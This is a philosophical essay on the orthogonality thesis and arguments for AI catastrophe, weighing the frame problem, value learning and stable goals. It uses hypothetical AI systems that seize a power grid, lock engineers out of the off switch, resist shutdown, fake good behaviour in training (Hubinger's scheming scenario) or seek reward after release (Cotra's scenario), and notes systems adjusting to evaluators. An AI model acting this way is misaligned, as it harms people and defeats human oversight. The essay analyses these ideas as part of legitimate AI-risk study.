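The orthogonality thesis becomes more precise if we describe the inside of a simple planner. It has a way of generating possible plans, a model that gives the probability of each outcome under each plan, and a score, which is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. To find a plan's expected score, the planner multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

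expected score of plan *p* = Σ P(*o* | *p*) × S(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

The planner then picks the plan with the highest expected score. The score S is an input, and the rest of the planner works the same way whatever S measures. The restated thesis is that for more or less any score, there could be a planner with more or less any level of skill at finding plans that do well by it. Tarsney uses the same model of choice, calls the score by its standard name, "utility", and notes that the model is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

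Suppose that such a program runs a wire factory for a year, its score is the number of paperclips the factory makes, and it has come up with three plans:

- **Carry on.** The factory makes a million paperclips for certain.
- **Refit the machines.** There is an 80% chance that this raises output to 1.5 million, and a 20% chance that the machines break down and make only half a million.
- **Take the town's electricity.** The program breaks into the controls of the local power grid, diverts the supply to the factory and locks the engineers out of the off switch. The factory stands idle while it prepares. There is a 50% chance that this works and the factory makes 6 million, and a 50% chance that the engineers notice and shut everything down before it has made any.

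The score could instead be the number of staples, which the same factory can make from the same wire. The factory would make 2 million if it carried on as before. The refit doesn't speed up stapling, so the factory would still make 2 million if the refit went well and 1 million if it didn't. It could make 12 million with the town's electricity.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|
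| Carry on | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Refit the machines | 0.8 × 1,500,000 + 0.2 × 500,000 = 1,300,000 | 0.8 × 2,000,000 + 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 1,800,000 |
| Take the electricity | 0.5 × 6,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 3,000,000 | 0.5 × 12,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 6,000,000 |

The new score reverses the order of the two harmless plans, but taking the electricity still ranks first. The code that generates plans, predicts outcomes and compares numbers has not changed, and nobody has had to persuade the program that staples are worth having.

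Other scores would lead to a different choice. If the program counted only the paperclips made this week, it would carry on, because both of the other plans begin by stopping the machines. If the score fell by 10 million whenever the town went dark, taking the electricity would have an expected score of minus 2 million, and the program would refit the machines. The score in the table leaves the town out, so a blackout doesn't lower it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that if a system optimizes over many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and we may care about one of those.

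The example also gives a meaning to Bostrom's word "motivated", because the program is motivated to make paperclips in the sense that the expected number of paperclips determines which plan it carries out. Yudkowsky observes in *Orthogonality Thesis* that such a machine has to answer only factual questions about how many paperclips a given policy would produce and which policy would produce a lot. It does not have to determine whether paperclips are good or whether it ought to make them.

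The program takes the electricity whether or not it has a genuine desire for paperclips. It has one if we hold, in the spirit of Hobbes, that seeing an outcome as good is just giving it a higher number. Otherwise, it has only a bare drive.

The example gives the program its plans and probabilities, which are the hard part in real life. Yudkowsky argues that a machine could find them. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, and we wouldn't forget to eat or to do useful scientific research along the way. So a mind can solve the problem, and among all possible designs there is a machine that solves it without being paid. He calls this the weak form of orthogonality. The strong form adds that such a machine needn't be twisted or inefficient, since the only difficulty it faces is making paperclips.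 *Orthogonality*, another of the book's online supplements, makes the same argument with tiny titanium cubes. A parent who had to sell cubes to feed a family wouldn't stop because cubes are boring, and another mind could have the same calculations connected directly to its actions.

The argument is persuasive about the calculations, but the parent and the people with the paperclip contract both see good in what the money will buy. Yudkowsky assumes that the rest of their planning could stay the same if they saw no such good. Some philosophers would define intelligence so that it includes having reasonable ends. Yudkowsky replies that if an agent can build structures around stars to collect their energy, it doesn't matter to our safety whether we call it intelligent. He is right about definitions, but this doesn't answer someone who thinks that an agent with unreasonable ends couldn't build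 such structures.

Armstrong points out another limit. He says the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for an AI built around a separate score, since we could swap that score for any other. But human beings and neural networks, including today's leading AI systems, are not built like that, and no one can open up a neural network and replace "paperclips" with "staples". For such systems he argues less directly. Someone who denies that an efficient agent could have a certain goal has to believe, among other things, that a society determined to build such an agent would fail even with huge resources and a million years. That is hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips. But this argument is little help in predicting which goals today's training methods are likely to produce, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the thesis has nothing to do with how easy it is to give an AI one goal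 or another.

### The risk argument without desire

With "score" and "planner" in place of words like "goal" and "pursue", the risk argument runs:

1. For almost any score, the plans that do best include gaining or keeping resources, options or control, so capable planners tend by default to choose such plans.
2. A planner's skill at finding high-scoring plans does not guarantee any particular score.
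3. It is hard to give a planner the score its designers intend, or at least hard to know before its release that they have succeeded.
4. So nobody should be extremely confident, before releasing a highly capable planner, that it will not choose such plans.
5. A planner with superhuman abilities that chooses such plans could disempower or destroy humanity.
6. So building such planners carries a risk of catastrophe.

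The change of words makes one step in the first premise easier. Thorstad objected that an agent may not pursue something even when it is useful for the agent's goals. He would not rob a bank, for example, even if it would serve his goals. A planner of this kind always takes the plan with the highest expected score, so if robbery scores highest, it robs the bank. If it cared about fairness as Thorstad does, the score would already include that concern.

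An AI system need not feel any pull towards money or power to seek them. Bostrom dislikes the term "AI drives", which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had used for such tendencies, because it suggests that the system feels such a pull. He remarks that people fill out their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

The argument now depends on the claim about "almost any score", and the weekly paperclip count shows that some scores give no support to a grab for power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also describe the danger in terms of optimization rather than desire. They write that resources or continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on the system and its constraints. Formal attempts to prove something stronger rely on substantial assumptions. But the claim was just as uncertain when the premise was about goals.

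The premise now covers only systems that work like planners, or nearly so, rather than agents in general. Carlsmith considers stating the argument without words like "agency" and "objectives", and describing only how AI systems might behave in situations unlike their training. He is open to the idea, but thinks the argument is strongest if we expect something like agentic planning to develop. So the argument still relies on some psychology, but it is about planning and prediction, not about seeing anything as good.

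The second premise is trivially true, as Armstrong says, for planners with a separate score for outcomes. It is more speculative for neural networks, because training produces their abilities and goals together. That would be so whether or not we called the goals desires, so again, removing desire from the argument doesn't weaken the premise.

The third premise is, if anything, easier to defend without assuming that the system has desires. Designers who watch a system behave well in tests are like someone watching the mouse, because many different scores could explain what they see. If the score isn't written explicitly in the system, they can't look it up.

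The fourth step follows from the first three, as before. The fifth may seem to need real desire, because Carlsmith thinks the danger comes from systems that are *trying* to get and keep power. He observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to stop anyone from cleaning it up. Similarly, in 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes, but it did nothing to stop people from switching it off.

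The factory program does try, in the sense that matters here. If the engineers install a second off switch, the program's forecast for its old plan gets worse, and it searches for a plan that gets around both switches. MIRI makes a similar point about Deep Blue. Someone trapped on a giant chessboard, about to be crushed by a robotic knight under Deep Blue's control, would care about which outcomes Deep Blue promotes and how well it promotes them, not whether it was really playing chess.

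Without genuine desires, AI systems may lack the persistence that would support the fifth premise. A person who wants power usually still wants it next week and in a different job, whereas a planner may stop when its task ends. Carlsmith's definition explicitly includes systems that have objectives only once someone gives them a task. Soares argued in 2023 that skill at long tasks tends to come with wanting in the behavioral sense, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this.

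Kraus doubts the book's version of the argument for reasons that have nothing to do with desire. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard it is to align an AI with human interests, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Accepting or rejecting the guise of the good wouldn't answer any of these questions.

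The critic has a more promising objection to the word "capable". Every line of the new argument assumes that a planner could predict and search well enough to outwit us in a world much larger than a chessboard without ever judging whether anything is worth doing.

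## The view that flexible pursuit of an end needs a grasp of value

The program that ran the wire factory was given its three plans. A real machine in its place would have to think of the power grid on its own. The town also has a church, a swimming pool and several thousand bicycles, and nothing in the goal of making paperclips singles out the grid as worth thinking about. Some philosophers believe that telling what is worth thinking about from what isn't takes evaluative grasp, the ability to judge what is worth pursuing, as distinct from knowing what leads to what. If so, a machine without that ability would be too stupid to threaten anyone, and a machine with it would probably not devote itself to paperclips.

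This is a better reply to the behavioral view than saying that machines have no feelings, because its proponents accept that behavior is what we should worry about. They deny that a drive without a grasp of value could produce the dangerous behavior.

### The frame problem

The frame problem is the difficulty of telling what is relevant without checking everything. It began as a narrow puzzle in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a computer that has one rule for how painting an object changes its color and another for how moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and carries it into the garden, the computer can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its color unchanged. The programmer could add a rule for everything that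 each action doesn't change, but a hundred actions and a thousand properties would take almost a hundred thousand rules. Logicians have more or less solved this puzzle by having the computer assume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for a bigger problem, which Dennett introduces in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot has this information but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come along. The designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still working through them, just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The designers'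 third robot sorts side effects into relevant and irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while it sits outside the door, adding thousands of irrelevant facts to a list of things to ignore.

Telling a robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help much, because relevance depends on the task. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea needs to notice that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, while one that is cleaning the cupboard needs to notice that the shelf is now bare. A programmer could write rules for recognizing each situation, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that the robot would then have to know which features of a situation are relevant to recognizing it, and so on without end. People get by with rough shortcuts and often overlook things, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that these shortcuts don't explain how people know where to stop looking.

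Perhaps people can tell what is relevant because they care about things. Ronald de Sousa suggested in 1987 that emotion is nature's solution to the frame problem, and Seager, who develops the idea, observes that emotions focus our attention quickly and effortlessly on what matters. A man who smells smoke in his kitchen doesn't first have to work out that the color of the curtains is irrelevant. Something other than emotion might do the same job, but the critics have some reason to suspect that a machine with no sense of what matters would end up like one of Dennett's robots.

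### A chess computer that leaves the board

Müller and Cannon use the frame problem against the case for AI risk, which they reduce to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis holds. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. The premise about losing control is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater and covers virtually everything people think about, including ethics. So they conclude that the argument is invalid.

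Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis would hold for only part of what the machine can do, and the rest of its intelligence might lead it to change its goal.

The argument would be valid if both premises were about instrumental intelligence, so Müller and Cannon ask whether such intelligence would be enough to make a machine dangerous. AlphaGo already plays Go better than any human, and it threatens nobody. More skill at Go would not change this, because the program has no information about the world beyond the board. They then consider Omohundro's example of a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. It works out that it would play better with more computing power, that it needs electricity, and that it can't play if someone switches it off. It may then study its opponents' psychology, and decide that the safest course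 is to take the world's energy supply or kill everyone.

This computer becomes a threat only if it stops treating its problem as one about chess moves. Müller and Cannon call this stepping out of a frame, and they regard it as a mark of general intelligence. Human players do it too, but not only to win. An adult may let a small child win because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, or she may stop playing because something more important has come up. If the computer can step out of the frame to notice the power supply, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also notice that chess is not worth a human life.

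They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order and stay alive, and the order defines his problem. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may realize that it is better to lose this battle in order to win the war. The comparison shows that a capable agent can't treat every goal as fixed. But the general gives up the battle for the sake of the war, without asking whether the war is worth winning. A paperclip maximizer could be just as flexible, abandoning one factory to save ten others, without questioning whether paperclips are worth making.

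Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo and list fourteen thoughts it might have. People who worry about AI suppose that the program could have four of them, including the thoughts that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, that it can't win if it is turned off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They suppose that it couldn't have the other ten, which include the thoughts that winning by better play is more honorable than winning by bribery, that stabbing people hurts them and is therefore something to avoid, that some things matter more than winning at Go, and that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon write that the line between the two groups "seems to be arbitrary."

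This is a dilemma for defenders of the risk argument. If the program's intelligence is too narrow to consider which goals are better, it is probably also too narrow to act outside the game of Go. If it is broad enough to act outside the game, defenders have to explain why the program would never reconsider its goal.

The line is less arbitrary than it looks, because some of the ten closed thoughts combine a fact with a verdict. A program that planned to stab someone would need to know that stabbing hurts, if only to predict that the victim will resist. It might still lack the further judgment that this counts against stabbing. The four open thoughts are all about what would help the program win. Even the thought that it "should" kill all humans means only that doing so would help. A defender can therefore draw the line between judging what leads to what and judging what is worth doing, and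 the question is whether a real mind could be good at the first without using the second. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could reflect on its final goal and would nearly always keep it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that arguments of this type misconstrue the claim that intelligence and goals are independent.

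Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the risk argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. The other is that a machine could see that its goal is bad and still not be moved to change it, as Hume's theory of motivation would allow. They don't refute either assumption, but they reasonably object that people who rely on one should say so and argue for it. They also accept that a purely instrumental AI, which they would not call superintelligent in the general sense, could do very significant and perhaps even catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly.

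### Values that narrow the search

It remains unclear why noticing what is relevant should involve values at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) offers an explanation that starts with animals. An animal's sense of taste makes it spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection, which would otherwise have killed the animal. Heylighen thinks that our values developed from them. Later selectors work further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorny bush, but an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush altogether.

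These selectors also determine what an animal notices, which is mainly dangers and things it can use. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values evolved together and that neither works without the other. The selectors do not add up to one overall score. A hungry animal may search for food until it hears a twig crack, and then act out of fear instead.

He uses some large numbers to show what would happen without them. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, there are

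30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible games, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. In the real world, where anything might happen next, there is no limit at all. A machine that judged every step only by its effect on the final number of paperclips would have to search through all of this. If it tried to remove every obstacle to its plans, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and software bugs, and then how its remedies affect one another. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but invites rust, and replacing metal with concrete brings problems of its own. Heylighen says that no amount of computing power could finish the job, and that a machine like this is therefore astronomically unlikely to wipe out humanity.

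A dangerous machine wouldn't need to search through every possibility, which the numbers show is impossible. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without examining 10⁸⁸ games. The factory program needs only a plan that gets past the engineers, not the best possible one, and it can deal with termites when they turn up. Heylighen accepts that shortcuts can shorten a search, but he replies that most of them work only in one field, such as chess, and that a more general method needs a way to tell at every step whether things are getting better. That is plausible, but for a paperclip maximizer "better" could just mean more likely to lead to paperclips. A large stock of learned rules of thumb about what tends to help would be a set of values only in the sense that it ranks some options above others.

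He also warns that a system under strong pressure to maximize one measure will tend to exploit loopholes, and accepts that this is a real problem in training AI. But a system has to search its options fairly well to find a loophole that its designers missed, so it seems unlikely that the same system would be so overwhelmed by possibilities that it gets nothing done.

Heylighen thinks that language models avoid the frame problem differently. They go straight to the most plausible next words, given what people have written in similar contexts, instead of listing and rating every possible continuation. People mostly write things that their readers will find acceptable, so a plausible continuation tends to be decent as well as correct. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong" rather than "a type of motor sport". If someone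 asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material, even if it knows a technique that could turn living tissue into paperclips. So he believes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn values from the same texts they learn everything else from.

This is a good reason to expect language models to be unlike Bostrom's maximizer, at least by default. But people also write about coups, frauds and murders, and a model that can continue those texts has learned something about how to carry out such acts. Heylighen himself gives the example of an AI that tries to help a user who is about to lose his job by digging up incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks training can prevent such obvious wrongs, and perhaps it can. But if absorbed values reliably ruled out bad means,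 preventing the blackmail would not take extra training.

Language models have not fully escaped the frame problem either. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how well they reason about actions, found that they sometimes lost track of the state of objects and overlooked the indirect effects of their actions. They fail like Dennett's first robot, which acted promptly but brought the bomb along, rather than like his later robots, which never acted at all. A machine that acts without noticing everything relevant may fail at its task and can still be dangerous.

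Even if Heylighen is right that intelligence requires values, they needn't be values we would like. A tiger, for example, has an excellent sense of what is relevant to it. Heylighen himself warns that if AI agents could copy themselves, and the copies that spread best survived, they might evolve values of their own and compete with us for electricity. Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what matters to a being depends on what kind of being it is. He proposes making AI as similar to humans as possible, with a precarious, living body, though he points out that humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic, and expects that fully general intelligence will need a body and that having one will give machines the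 foundations of our morality.

### Deciding what counts as a paperclip

A machine that was good at searching would still have to know what it was looking for. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that the goal of making paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips that snap on first use, or clips in a computer simulation. It also leaves open whether something counts as a paperclip if nobody will ever clip paper with it, because the machine is turning all the people and paper into paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine built to maximize paperclips is much less of a threat.

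No programmer could answer all these questions in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. But it is puzzling how anything could do that. A machine can learn whether to mine more ore by checking whether the ore leads to more paperclips. To learn a better final goal, it would need a further standard to check the goal against, and then meeting that standard would have been its final goal all along. If it changed its goal without one, the change would be arbitrary, and it wouldn't have learned anything.

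His solution is that we can reason about an end by making it more specific. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to care more about warmth and good cheer than about money, we could say that he has found a better way to get the happiness he always wanted, though "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hardly different from working out what to want. The standard for this reasoning is coherence, or how well all of one's goals and beliefs fit together. For example, a machine can't coherently both require and forbid clips shorter than 20 nanometers, or aim to make them out of a material it believes doesn't exist.

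Petersen argues that coherence would eventually make the machine ethical. A coherent plan has to fit with what the agent will want later. He illustrates this with Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her need to plan against her own later resistance casts some doubt on Bostrom's claim that such a person could be an excellent planner.

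Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's later selves and its descendants. Petersen thinks the line between its earlier versions and its designers is just as blurred, so the machine would try to make its goal fit with theirs by asking what they wanted paperclips for. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way, so it would end up trying to make everyone's goals fit together, which he thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

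The appeal to what the designers wanted is the hardest step to accept. They wanted useful paperclips, but a machine could know that without caring about it, much as children can understand what their parents hoped for and do something else. Interpreting the machine's goal is a real problem, but the machine could be dangerous under many interpretations. The factory program would take the town's electricity whether it was counting paperclips or staples, and it would probably do so for flimsy paperclips too.

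Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He allows that someone might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, leaving the machine nothing to learn. In that case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

### What an agent needs evaluation for

The arguments in this debate support three different claims, which are easy to confuse. A capable agent might need to evaluate things in order to:

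- find means, by picking out the few options that deserve attention;
- interpret its end, by deciding what would count as achieving it;
- keep its end under review, by asking whether it is worth pursuing at all.

The frame problem and Heylighen's large numbers are mainly about finding means to an end. The chess program that came to favor rooks on the c-file evaluates means to winning without judging whether winning is good. The online essay *emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* draws a similar distinction between means and ends. It accepts Hume's gap between facts and values as a strong reason to think that a machine's final goal could be amoral, but only a weak reason to think that the way it pursues that goal could be. If language models do learn some decency about means from human writing, that would make them safer, even if their final goal were to make paperclips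 and they saw nothing good in paperclips.

Interpreting an end doesn't require approving of it. A parking attendant may have to decide whether a motorcycle with a sidecar counts as a car. In a difficult case, she might ask what the people who wrote the rule were trying to achieve. She can do this well while thinking that the rule is pointless.

Only the claim about review resembles the guise of the good. To ask whether paperclips are worth making is to consider whether there is anything good about them, and an agent that had to keep asking would be unlike Quinn's radio man, who turns on radios without seeing any point in it. But the two ideas are different. A dog may see its dinner as good without being able to ask whether dinner is worth having, and a smoker may review his habit, find nothing good about it, and keep smoking.

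Müller and Cannon need the claim about review, but their chess computer example shows only that a dangerous machine must be very flexible about means. Their best evidence for the stronger claim is that people, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so it is reasonable to expect that a machine with general intelligence could too. But people vary a great deal in how often they do this, and some very capable people have spent their lives on ends they never questioned. A machine that reviewed its ends also wouldn't necessarily arrive at better ones. It might just keep changing them, which could make it less dangerous for a different reason, because it would have to keep the same goal for quite a while to take over a power grid.

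## The view that the risk needs stable goals

Some people think the risk depends on goals that a system carries from one situation to the next and that people can't easily change. They agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that it makes no difference to safety whether an AI system genuinely desires anything, but they deny that flexibly pursuing whatever someone asks for is enough to make it dangerous. For example, an AI assistant may spend Monday planning one user's wedding and Tuesday looking for a bug in another user's program. It works around obstacles in both jobs, so it passes the behavioral test for having a goal, but on Tuesday it does nothing to promote the wedding.

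### Two senses of "want"

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023), Soares argues that language models' weakness at long tasks and their apparent lack of wants are "more-or-less the same fact". Models at the time were good at answering questions and poor at long projects. Soares was responding to people who concluded that the warnings about machines with goals had been mistaken, and who asked when those who had given them would change their minds. In a large engineering project, he argues, things keep going wrong, and a system that switched to a new target after every setback would rarely finish. A system that does finish must keep returning to the same target, and that is all he means by wanting. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody says a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled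 itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares adds that the system needn't want what its trainers intended, though he acknowledges giving even less argument for this claim. Natural selection favored humans who left many descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A machine that had a similar mix of wants and was very good at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

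Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, thinks this argument changes the meaning of "want" halfway through. In a reply to the post, he observed that a language model will already suggest ways to achieve something if a user asks, and will suggest others when obstacles appear. If that counts as wanting, people can control what the model wants by changing the prompt. But the risk argument relies on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. Christiano thinks the important question is what happens when someone asks a system that is good at getting X to get Y instead. The system might keep pursuing X, or it might have been using only a general skill at working out what leads to what, which it could also apply to Y.

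One defender of the post answered that we should first ask whether success at long tasks goes with wanting, and only then ask the separate question of whether people will be able to see and control the wants. That is a fair reading of the post's title. But Soares also concludes that the machine would resist being shut down, which requires an answer to the second question too.

Other defenders said that the world is too unpredictable to plan a long project fully in advance. Even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game, so a model running such a project has to keep planning as it goes. Critics replied that a short program could give the model the latest results at each step and ask it what to do next. The model would need no goal beyond answering the current question, although the model and the program together would steer steadily towards an outcome. The combination could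 still do harm, but its goal would be written in plain words in the program, where people could edit it.

Christiano also thought the evidence was going against Soares, because models were getting better at longer and longer tasks. He asked for an example of a task that no AI could do until it wanted things. A defender of Soares passed on an example Soares had given elsewhere, in which a model trained only on text from before 1990 would have to come up with certain later ideas about what a superintelligent machine should do. This tests original thinking, and it isn't obvious why a model would need stable goals to pass.

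### Why everything maximizes something

The factory program always takes the plan with the highest expected score, and according to a standard argument, any sufficiently capable agent will come to behave in much the same way. Suppose a woman would pay a dollar to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for the apple. She could end up three dollars poorer with the same apple. An agent that scores every outcome consistently and always maximizes the expected score can't lose money this way. We would expect a clever machine to avoid such losses, so we might expect it to maximize some expected score.

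The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that this tells us nothing, because any behavior at all maximizes some score. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, sets out his argument in order to answer it. Imagine a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. Write *h* for everything that has happened up to a given moment, and π(*h*) for whatever the creature does next. Now give every possible history of the world a score:

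U = 1 if the creature does π(*h*) at every moment, and U = 0 otherwise

The creature always scores 1 and nothing could score more, so it is a perfect maximizer. Giving every history a score of zero would also make it one. We can excuse the woman with the fruit in the same way, since she may just enjoy swapping. Grace gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The airline hasn't tricked him, because he wanted to be in Paris for a while.

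If all we know about a machine is that it maximizes some score, we can't tell whether it will take over the power grid or just twitch in place. Grace accepts the logic but thinks it matters less than it seems to. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy sitting there, and the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the argument is over. Similarly, a machine whose internal preferences conflict has something to gain from resolving the conflict, even if an outsider could invent a score that its present behavior maximizes. She guesses that resolving it would tend to make the machine more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. But she doesn't know how strong this pressure toward consistency is, and it hasn't made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. It may not apply at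 all to a system with nothing like preferences.

We can use a goal to predict behavior only if we specify the goal before we see the behavior. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an online essay skeptical of the usual takeover stories, gives the example of a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. The experimenter then puts the rat six steps away. If the rat has only learned a series of movements, it will take three steps and paw the air, but if it is trying to press the lever, it will take six.

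According to the essay, a system has a goal only if it keeps aiming at the same end when its surroundings change and can get around obstacles. A cactus fails the second requirement, because it grows spines to keep animals away even in a greenhouse with no animals. An ant infected with a certain parasite fails the first. It looks for food, which helps it survive, but every night it climbs a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it.

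A score can also predict behavior if the system uses it. *Two Tales* distinguishes a system whose behavior we can fit to some score afterwards from one that runs on a fixed score. The factory program runs on a fixed score, so we can work out what it would do if the engineers added another switch. The same distinction matters to the Hobbesian view that seeing good in an outcome is just scoring it higher. If numbers that an observer made up afterwards were enough, the creature on the ground would see good in every twitch. On any sensible version of that view, the number has to affect what the system does.

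### Measuring how far a system has a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the measure from MacDermott and colleagues, which depends on how well a supposed goal predicts behavior, has trouble with goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, all paths are equally good ways of getting cheese, so the measure gives zero both to a mouse that is searching hard and to one that is wandering about. Zero is also the highest score any behavior could get in that maze, so it doesn't rule out that a mouse is looking for cheese.

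A method that Everitt and colleagues published in 2025 handles this better. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the researchers test what a language model can do, calculate how well it would do a task if it used those abilities fully, and compare that with its actual performance. This distinguishes a model that can't do something from one that isn't really trying. But it measures how hard a model tries at a task someone has set, which is the kind of wanting that Christiano considers harmless. A model could get the highest possible score and still drop the task as soon as a user told it to.

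Other researchers look inside the system. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, to recognize goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal leaves a distinctive trace, since different systems could pursue the same goal by very different internal means. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell which task a network had learned from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The classifiers did no better than chance. This suggests that goals may be hard to read directly from a network's weights, but Xu and Rivera used the activity of a running model, which may be more revealing.

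Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI agents in realistic simulations and observe, for example, whether a pattern of behavior persists as conditions change. That would suit the stable-goals view well. We can move the mouse to another maze and see whether its behavior persists, even if we never settle exactly what it wants. But an AI system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that systems already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

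### Four properties of a dangerous goal

*Two Tales* examines two well-known accounts of how training could lead to an AI takeover. In the first, from the researcher Evan Hubinger, a model forms a goal that its designers don't share, realizes that it is in training, and behaves well so that it can pursue the goal later. In the second, from Ajeya Cotra, a model learns to value the high marks it gets in training, and after its release it seizes control in order to secure more of them. Neither model could be like the assistant with the wedding and the bug. Each needs a goal that concerns what happens after the current task and stays the same from one task to another. If we add Soares's point about shutdown, the risk argument needs a goal with four properties:

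- it is about the state of the world;
- it has a long horizon;
- it persists across contexts;
- the system resists attempts to correct it.

A chess program plans many moves ahead, but one of Soares's critics observed that it does nothing to stop a person who tips over the board or refuses to move its pieces. Its goal is a position in the game, which doesn't involve the physical board. A system can also care about its own conduct rather than results. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) distinguishes goals, which concern consequences, from principles such as honesty and keeping promises. Whether a system sees its goal as good doesn't affect whether the goal has this first property. A person can see good in an elegant game or an honest answer as well as in a colony on Mars, and the factory program counts real paperclips without seeing any good in them.

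How far ahead an AI system's goals extend depends partly on its training. Another critic of Soares imagined a system working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour's work by how much it seems to help. The system might learn to aim for a good rating each hour, with no interest in how the project turns out. Here too, it doesn't seem to matter whether the system has genuine desires. Thirst is a genuine desire that usually extends only to the next drink, and a bare drive can extend to next year if the score includes next year's paperclips.

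Most of the disagreement is about whether goals persist. *Two Tales* accepts that future systems will often plan well beyond the current task. One might set reminders so that a user gets to a meeting next Thursday, and then work on a scientific question for somebody else. It may follow the same general rule both times, such as doing what the user asks within certain standards, but have no single outcome that it is always trying to bring about.

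Hubinger has two arguments for expecting more than this. One is that an unlimited goal is simpler than the same goal with restrictions on when and where it applies, and so easier for a network to learn. *Two Tales* replies that the scheming model needs everything the obedient one needs, including an understanding of the task and of what its trainers want. It also needs a further goal and a way to notice when it could get away with a takeover, so it is hard to see why it would be simpler.

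Hubinger's other argument is that a great many long-term goals would lead a model to behave well in training, while only one is the goal its designers intended. *Two Tales* answers with a parody by Quintin Pope. There are also many ways for an image generator to draw a secret llama and erase it before drawing what the user asked for, but nobody expects image generators to do so. The number of possible long-term goals matters only if we already have a reason to think the model will have one.

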